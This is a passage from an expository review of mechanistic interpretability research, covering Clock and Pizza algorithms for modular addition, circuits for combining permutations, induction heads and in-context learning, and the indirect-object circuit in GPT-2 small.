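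This supports Furman's point that a program can look disordered when examined with the wrong tool. But the task is hardly new because, as Power and colleagues had noted, a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols can't distinguish multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime from adding modulo one less than that prime. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which a programmer could compute in one line, their networks memorised the training examples and failed to generalise within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

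## Do separately trained networks learn the same algorithm?

If training finds the best program for a task, networks trained separately on that task should learn the same program, but if training collects whatever rules happen to lower the loss, they should learn different rules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that networks with different random starts, widths and architectures develop similar representations, and suggests that the cause may be structure in the data. Such similarity could come from shared narrow rules as well as from shared programs. Differences between networks would count against the idea that training finds a single best program, but each network could still be running a program of its own.

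### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One learns its attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. The other has fixed attention that weights both numbers equally. Both networks place the numbers on circles and add without error. Zhong and colleagues call the rotation procedure from the previous section the Clock. They found that the network with fixed attention uses a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

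The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. For 7 and 11, which also add up to 6 modulo 12, the midpoint lies towards 9. All pairs with the sum 6 therefore have midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, and every other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

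The network that Yip and colleagues analysed doubles the midpoint's angle, which sends opposite midpoints to the same position. For example, 3 and 9 are at 90 and 270 degrees from the top, and both angles double to 180 degrees, the position of 6. This doesn't require the Clock's multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

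The Pizza, unlike the Clock, cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the clock face. For example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In general, the Pizza multiplies the Clock's score for each answer by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the same factor that weakened some pairs in the network of Yip and colleagues.

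Zhong and colleagues used the factor to tell the procedures apart. Their "distance irrelevance" measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza. "Gradient symmetricity" measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the vector for b. The Pizza treats the two vectors alike because it averages them, while in the Clock the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

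| Measurement | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle kept, the network with fixed attention failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as expected if it uses the Pizza algorithm. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

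Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention partway between fixed and learned. As the learned share rose, the networks shifted quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger learned share to shift. Supporters of the view that networks compute programs can accept this, since the most efficient program may depend on which operations an architecture makes easy. But some networks seemed to mix the procedures, with some circles working like a Clock and others like a Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6–12% of networks with two to four layers. The test was strict, but some networks that failed it arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the procedures those networks used.

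### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify a whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

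A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller divisors to use in this way, but a frequency can group numbers similarly. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron may respond to 84, 92, 100, 108 and 3, most strongly to those in the middle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their account, a network uses a handful of frequencies, has neurons that mark approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up the results. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller divisors, their networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

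McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring connected points that is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. By that standard, Zhong and colleagues found two implementations of one algorithm. The standard is loose, though, because it doesn't specify how a network computes the quantities its neurons respond to. The number of frequencies also varies. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency, which is 29 for modulo 59. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

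In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together, rather than one at a time, and examined the values that these neurons receive, before ReLU, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. In both a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, these values formed a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza's midpoints make. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for fixed and learned attention. In networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side, the values formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead, but adding its coordinates in pairs turns it into the disc.

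This doesn't explain away the differences Zhong and colleagues measured. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and the midpoint is always at least about 3% of the circle's radius from the center. A network that processes the disc precisely enough could still find the right line, so two networks may start from the same disc and differ in what they do next. Nanda and colleagues' original network also fits the claim poorly. Attention did the multiplying for two of its five frequencies, so parts of the Clock do seem to occur, though its pure form may be rare.

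### Two readings of the same shuffles

A second dispute concerns networks that combine shuffles. Suppose three cards are in the order ABC. Swapping the first two and then moving the first card to the end gives ACB, while doing these in the opposite order gives CBA. The shuffles of three cards form a group, which is a collection of operations where combining any two gives another in the collection, one changes nothing, and each can be undone. Addition modulo 113 also forms a group, in which adding a number is like turning a ring by that many places, but the order of the additions makes no difference.

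Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take any two of these shuffles and output the single shuffle with the same combined effect. They proposed that the networks use matrix representations, which assign each shuffle a square grid of numbers so that multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. In the simplest version, the grid is five by five, with a 1 wherever an object moves from one position to another and 0 everywhere else. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies the combined grid by the grid that undoes that answer, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

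The sum of a grid's diagonal is the number of objects that end up where they started. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other, since you can't misplace only one object. The networks mostly use a more compact four-by-four version, whose diagonal sum is always 1 lower. For modular addition, the grids are two-by-two rotations, one kind for each frequency, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case of this one.

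In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, this four-by-four representation and a simpler one, which records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only the logits predicted from these two representations lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the four-by-four grid of the combined shuffle from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. But the researchers treated the multiplication, which has to happen in the ReLU neurons, as a black box.

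In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons' inputs before ReLU took only a few distinct values, which depended on cosets. The 24 shuffles that leave object 1 in place form a smaller group within the 120. Applying the same shuffle after each of them gives a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move object 1 to position 5.

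One of their example neurons in effect checks whether the combined shuffle moves object 1 to position 5. It adds one number for each shuffle:

| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves object 1 to k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Second shuffle moves the object at k to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the first shuffle moves object 1 to position 2 and the second moves the object at position 2 to position 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the positions don't match, the sum is not zero. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together they identify any shuffle.

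Both accounts lead to the same ranking of answers. The coset circuit effectively counts how many objects a possible answer sends to the same position as the correct shuffle, and summing the diagonal of the five-by-five grid gives the same count. Finding logits that match the diagonal sums therefore doesn't establish that a network multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues started from the modular addition result and translated the weights into representations, which made one pattern obvious. Stander and colleagues plotted the untranslated values and saw a different pattern.

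Stander and colleagues also tested a prediction that follows only from their account. If ReLU loses information by discarding negative sums, replacing it with an absolute value should reduce the loss. When they made this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

### Checking the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks and found that both descriptions were true of single neurons. Each neuron used one representation, and its inputs were nearly constant on cosets. But neither account precisely described how the neurons work together. In the coset account, for example, many sets of values cancel for the right pairs, but some of them also nearly cancel for wrong pairs and would make a poor network.

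Their own account uses a small set of arrows that every shuffle's matrix rearranges among themselves. For four objects, the arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five, they are five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a full circuit for five objects has at least 25 neurons, all of which measure the arrows against the same direction. If every pair is present and the neurons all share that direction, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct one, whichever two shuffles the network combines.

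To check this, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network from the explanation and calculated the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. They also calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. The idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one pair is enough to check it. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the real network on all 14,400 pairs.

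The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. A proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues may have translated the coset account into a proof too pessimistically, so this doesn't refute it. But they also repeated the causal tests of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot describe and got similar results, so passing those tests is weaker evidence for the account than it seemed.

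The networks all had the same architecture and task but started from different random weights. Many of those without a guarantee lacked some pairs of arrows or had no single shared direction. Those without a shared direction also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training doesn't always find the best circuit available, even on a task this small.

### What stays the same between runs

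Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which all networks learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks follow the same principles but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. Their results supported only the weak form. Across 50 runs on the shuffles of five objects, networks differed in which representations they learned and how many.

The choice of representation was only partly random. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that the networks learned one four-by-four representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and at least 100 for the rarer one. Across all representations, those with smaller sets of arrows were more common. This is some of the better evidence that training tends to produce mechanisms that need fewer neurons, though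 it doesn't always produce the same one.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of modular addition to groups in general. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on every pair of elements in a group. In their mathematical model of training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation (counting mirror-image ones as the same). For groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, all representations are equally likely, and the random starting weights determine which one a neuron learns, as they do for the frequencies in modular addition.

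In language models, the answer also depends on which parts researchers compare. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of small language models from different random starts. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in a middle one. Weight decay made the heads more consistent across copies, and the residual stream varied much less than the heads did. The copies may therefore compute similar information but divide the work differently among their heads.

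*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained networks learn the same features in rotated coordinates. If so, their activations should match after the right rotation, even though their raw weights look different. The paper's data from small transformers fit this proposal, but shared features don't guarantee a shared procedure. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from numbers on a circle but compute the answer differently.

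### Testing for a shared procedure

Researchers could avoid some of these disputes by comparing two networks without first naming the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a test that creates variants of network A by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether A's activations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of network B. If B is as close as the variants about half the time, the score is near 1 and the two networks probably share a procedure. If the variants are always closer, the score is 0.

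One study compared transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The networks came from six programs, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, with 100 networks built from each. Networks built from the same program had high similarity scores. The average was 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On a task of choosing between two names, language models scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 across the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

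The test still requires researchers to know which parts matter, and it compares activations only through linear maps. Researchers also have to choose how much detail to include when they describe an algorithm. Hardly any two networks are equivalent if the description includes every weight, while all networks that solve the task are equivalent if it includes only inputs and outputs. The Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm if the description includes only finding the angle of the sum and comparing it with each answer, but they differ if it also includes how the network finds that angle.

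A more decisive experiment would fix the level of comparison in advance. Researchers would train many addition networks that use a common frequency, fit a linear map from one network's activations to another's on some pairs of numbers, and use it to transplant activations for new pairs. If the second network can finish the first one's sums from activations transplanted at the MLP layer's output, the two share the intermediate result. If it can also do so from the layer's input, they share the step before it. If the first network fails on sums of nearly opposite numbers, the second should fail on them too after the transplant. The fraction of network pairs that pass at each point would measure how far training converges on one procedure.

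## Induction heads: a two-step copying procedure

The networks that add numbers or combine shuffles each learned one artificial task. Language models trained on ordinary text also contain a circuit that researchers can write down as a procedure. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, the circuit makes B more likely to come next. In pseudocode:

```
for every position i:  mark[i] = token[i - 1]
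find an earlier position j where mark[j] = token[now]
raise the score of token[j] as the next token
```

One attention head carries out the first line, and a head in a later layer carries out the other two. Elhage and colleagues found the pair in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and called the later head an induction head.

### How the two heads work together

Suppose a model has read "The Dursleys slept. The Durs" and has to predict the next token. "Dursleys" consists of three tokens:

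| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | slept | . | The | D | urs |
| Mark | none | The | D | urs | leys | slept | . | The | D |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into the later position's residual stream. Position 4 then holds both its own token, "leys", and the previous token, "urs". In the second layer, the induction head at position 9 computes its query from the current token, "urs". Its key weights use the copied tokens rather than each position's own token, so position 4 is the best match. Its value and output weights use position 4's own token to raise the logit for "leys".

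If the model then writes "leys", the same steps lead to position 5, where the mark is "leys", and the model predicts "slept". The circuit can therefore repeat a long passage one token at a time. If no mark matches, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

A single ordinary attention layer can't do this. Before attention, position 4 contains nothing about the "urs" before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the token to be copied and the current token initially share no information. A second head in the same layer wouldn't help, because heads in one layer work in parallel and can't use each other's output.

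One-layer models copy more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training data, and make those tokens more likely to be predicted next. This could work for "urs" and "leys" if the name "Dursley" appeared often in the training data, but it fails for two tokens that rarely occur together.

### Evidence from the weights

Elhage and colleagues checked their account by multiplying together the weights that connect the current token and the marks to the attention score. This gives a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If the induction head looks for identical tokens, the entries that pair each token with itself should be high.

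They summarised these enormous matrices by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means the matrix matches some combination of tokens with itself, and a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both the matching and the copying matrices. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens.

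The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. After publication, the researchers found a software bug that had hidden some connections between heads. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the pseudocode is a minimal version of what these heads do.

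Some models seem to use a different procedure. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported signs of it in GPT-2 in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In this procedure, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies the position of that occurrence to the current token. The induction head then attends to the position after it. In the example, the earlier head would copy the number 3 to position 9, and the induction head would attend to position 4. Both procedures give the same answer, but this one stores its intermediate result at the current token rather than at the token to be copied.

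### A sudden change early in training

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning and measured it by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. They proposed that induction heads, including heads that match text only loosely, produce most of this improvement in models of every size.

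"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. It identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because the full mechanism couldn't be traced through MLP layers. To qualify, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the logit of the token it attended to.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning rose in the same period from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. A nat is a unit of loss, and an improvement of 0.4 nats means the model assigns the right token roughly 1.5 times the probability. One-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from context.

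The models' predictions changed as one would expect from the circuit. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they got better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a recurring name. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times "Mrs" had appeared before.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers replaced each key with a learned mixture of that position's key and the previous position's key. This change to the architecture lets a head match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training than usual.

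They also ablated heads one by one. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Their own ratings of the evidence were lower for other models:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
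| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They had no ablations for the large models and at most 15 snapshots of each during training, so changes that seemed simultaneous might not have been. The sudden change could also be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and large models have more capacity for the others. A constant score also doesn't mean that the mechanism stays the same, because the loss on the 50th token keeps falling, which makes a further improvement of 0.4 nats harder.

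### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads that carry information about the task shown in the examples. Researchers can add up these heads' average outputs for a task, such as giving antonyms, and insert the resulting vector into the model as it processes a prompt without examples. The model then often performs the task.

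Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with these function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions and took the top 2% for each. In seven models, no head was in both groups. But heads that scored high on one function also tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating many induction heads also removed heads that carried function vectors.

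To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy on tasks with examples fell about as little as when they ablated random heads. When they ablated function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy fell substantially.

By contrast, the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models. Induction heads therefore help models predict long texts, but this is weak evidence that they explain how models learn tasks from examples.

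*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division of labour, and finds that models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads for both abilities than ordinary models do. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some function-vector heads work against the correct answer.

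Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model with less pressure to copy. They left out the loss on every token that an induction circuit could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random tokens. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

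On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the altered model scored 19.5% on average and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the researchers excluded prompts in which another example had the same answer, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads without the usual sudden drop in loss. It still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a model needs a few. But it is evidence against the idea that the sudden formation of induction heads is a necessary step.

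Copying can also compete with following rules in the prompt. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) defined made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt gave "zud-or-um" as the form for "big one" and asked for the "big many" form of "wug". Copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak".

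Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. In a small model, the researchers then penalised the heads that favoured copying until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the correct word. Combining rules from a prompt therefore seems to need its own mechanism as well as less copying.

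The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that many language models contain induction heads and use them to repeat text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would recall the items of a list in order. Ablating 50 induction heads lowered the probability of moving to the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

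Copying also depends on MLP layers. In *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the MLP layer next to the top induction head reduced copying nearly as much as ablating the head itself, or more. Larger models may also have more alternatives to induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but the one with 3 billion stayed above it.

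### Loose matches and meanings

Some induction heads do more than copy exact sequences. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found one that copied random tokens but also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in another language whose translation should come next. Another, which also copied random tokens, worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type.

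D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* how one mechanism can handle both exact and partial matches. They trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They proved that a two-layer transformer can compare all of these preceding tokens with the tokens before every earlier position. Each matching token multiplies that position's weight by a constant factor, which training can adjust.

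Suppose the context is the last two words, "the cat", and each matching word multiplies a position's weight by e², or about 7.4. A text contains "the cat sat" once, "my cat ran" three times, and twenty positions where neither preceding word matches. The exact match gets a weight of 54.6, the three partial matches get 7.4 each, and the other positions get 1 each. "Sat" then gets about 56% of the total weight and "ran" gets 23%. If each matching word multiplies the weight by e⁵ instead, "sat" gets 98%, and the head comes close to the exact copying in the pseudocode.

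The trained models showed the attention patterns that this account predicts. The procedure it describes resembles older statistical methods that fall back on shorter patterns when longer ones are too rare to be reliable. Loose matching doesn't require a separate rule for each kind of resemblance, but these results are for artificial sequences, not translation or categories of words.

Partly separate heads seem to handle matches in meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguished token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which copy a whole word's meaning. Concept heads attend to the last token of a word such as "waxwing", where the model has gathered information about the whole word.

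In Llama-2-7b, ablating token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Ablating concept heads had the opposite effect. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in a Pythia model.

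Feucht and colleagues also saved the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Doing the same with function-vector heads changed the output language but not the meaning. The model therefore represents a word's meaning and the output language separately enough for researchers to recombine them.

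### The copying circuit as a program

The basic circuit has a clear intermediate variable, the mark. Its two steps compose, because the induction head can't find its target until the previous-token head has written the marks. A few induction heads in the original two-layer model shared one previous-token head, and larger circuits in other models use induction heads as components. The circuit is reused across positions because of the architecture, as in InceptionV1. But training produced a matching rule that works across the vocabulary, when it could have stored separate pairs of words as one-layer models do.

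Induction heads can copy random tokens, so they can't be relying on a table of familiar phrases. But their copying has limits that the pseudocode doesn't. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters got worse at repeating random tokens as the repetition moved further from the original, even within the length of text used in training. These models had 13 to 15 induction heads at the shortest distance. Models with a built-in copying component copied almost perfectly and developed only about four, so training evidently builds fewer induction heads when another component already does the copying.

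As in InceptionV1, program-like steps can carry out a heuristic. The heuristic here is that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. It fails at "Mrs Potter", but the network applies it through a general procedure that works for almost any pair of tokens. Errors therefore occur when a text doesn't repeat itself, rather than when a pair is missing from a memorised list.

Swapping the marks would test the procedure most directly. In the Dursley example, an experimenter could swap the marks at positions 4 and 5, so that "slept" carries the mark "urs". The induction head should then attend to "slept" and make it the more likely continuation of "The Durs", even though English statistics would not favour it. In a model that uses the GPT-2 procedure, the same swap should change nothing, because the intermediate result is at position 9. Elhage and colleagues instead inferred the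 marks from the weights. Olsson and colleagues supported that inference by altering the keys to give a head access to the preceding token, which made a second layer unnecessary.

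## Circuits for single tasks in language models

Induction heads repeat earlier text, but many sentences need something else. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Copying whatever followed "to" last time would give "the". Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small picks the right name. In 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. They proposed that it follows three steps:

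1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once: John.
3. Output the name that is left: Mary.

They found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out this procedure:

| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Record where the repeated name first occurred |
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Copy "John" to the next position |
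| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Record the same location by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are off |

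The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to one chosen target. When the target was the logits, three heads stood out as name movers. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' value and output weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then targeted the name movers' queries, found four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards from there.

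The duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on a location rather than a name. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place did less than 8% as much. The location is like what programmers call a pointer, and it is a clear intermediate variable that works the same way for any name.

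On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, so it is fairly faithful. It also met the minimality criterion, since removing any head changed the score by at least 1% once certain other heads were gone. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09 logits, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out parts of the model that can do some of the same work.

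### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, but others attended equally to both names or favoured "John". The researchers suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

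Backup heads make ablation misleading, because someone who ablated the name movers and looked only at the output would conclude that they hardly matter. Which parts are important also depends on which others are running. The three-step procedure has no instruction for what to do if the last step fails. A programmer could add one, but the procedure would then need a way to detect the failure.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the network needs no such detector. They changed the output of two name movers in small steps, from its normal value to its value when the two names swap roles. The contributions of seven of the ten later heads, including five backup heads, changed in proportion to the intervention. If backup heads switched on only after a failure, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. In the intact model, part of each of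 these seven heads' output opposes the name movers' signal, and this opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. The effect was by far the largest in a negative name mover.

On this account, much of the apparent repair comes from reduced suppression of the remaining name. The last stage therefore looks less like an instruction to output that name and more like a sum of contributions for and against it. But two backup heads barely responded, and Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out that other components switch on only after an ablation.

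### Sentences that break the procedure

The three steps give no answer for texts that repeat both names, such as the original example with "Mary was happy" inserted just before John gives the drink, because removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output. When Wang and colleagues added a second "Mary" in a similar way, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a third "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. Repetition therefore affects the model's answer, as the circuit suggests, but the model still usually chose the right name when the three steps would have produced none.

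Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the isolated circuit on such sentences. They measured how far "Mary" scored above "John":

| Sentence | Full model | Isolated circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice, "John" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

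On the altered sentences, the circuit did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit, which is by replacing every connection outside it with an average. The only name that still reaches the duplicate-token heads is the second "John", so the isolated circuit has no information that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". The circuit's high score is an artefact of the test, which supplies part of the answer by leaving only "John" marked as repeated.

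When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with extra connections from the added words. They concluded that the circuit generalises well, which is true of its parts but not of the written procedure. A softer version of the procedure, which penalises a name for each repetition, also fails to generalise, because the model still prefers "Mary" when it occurs three times and "John" only twice.

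The model's rare mistakes on ordinary sentences suggest that the circuit leaves out other influences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the isolated circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors in a new set of sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, and barely reduced agreement on the sentences the model got right.

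In many of these errors, the object John gives affected which name the model chose. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from a word such as "bone" with the corresponding information for "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the extended circuit reproduced but the original did not. The three-step procedure doesn't take the object into account, but it is still a good summary of what usually happens, because the model made mistakes in under 1% of sentences.

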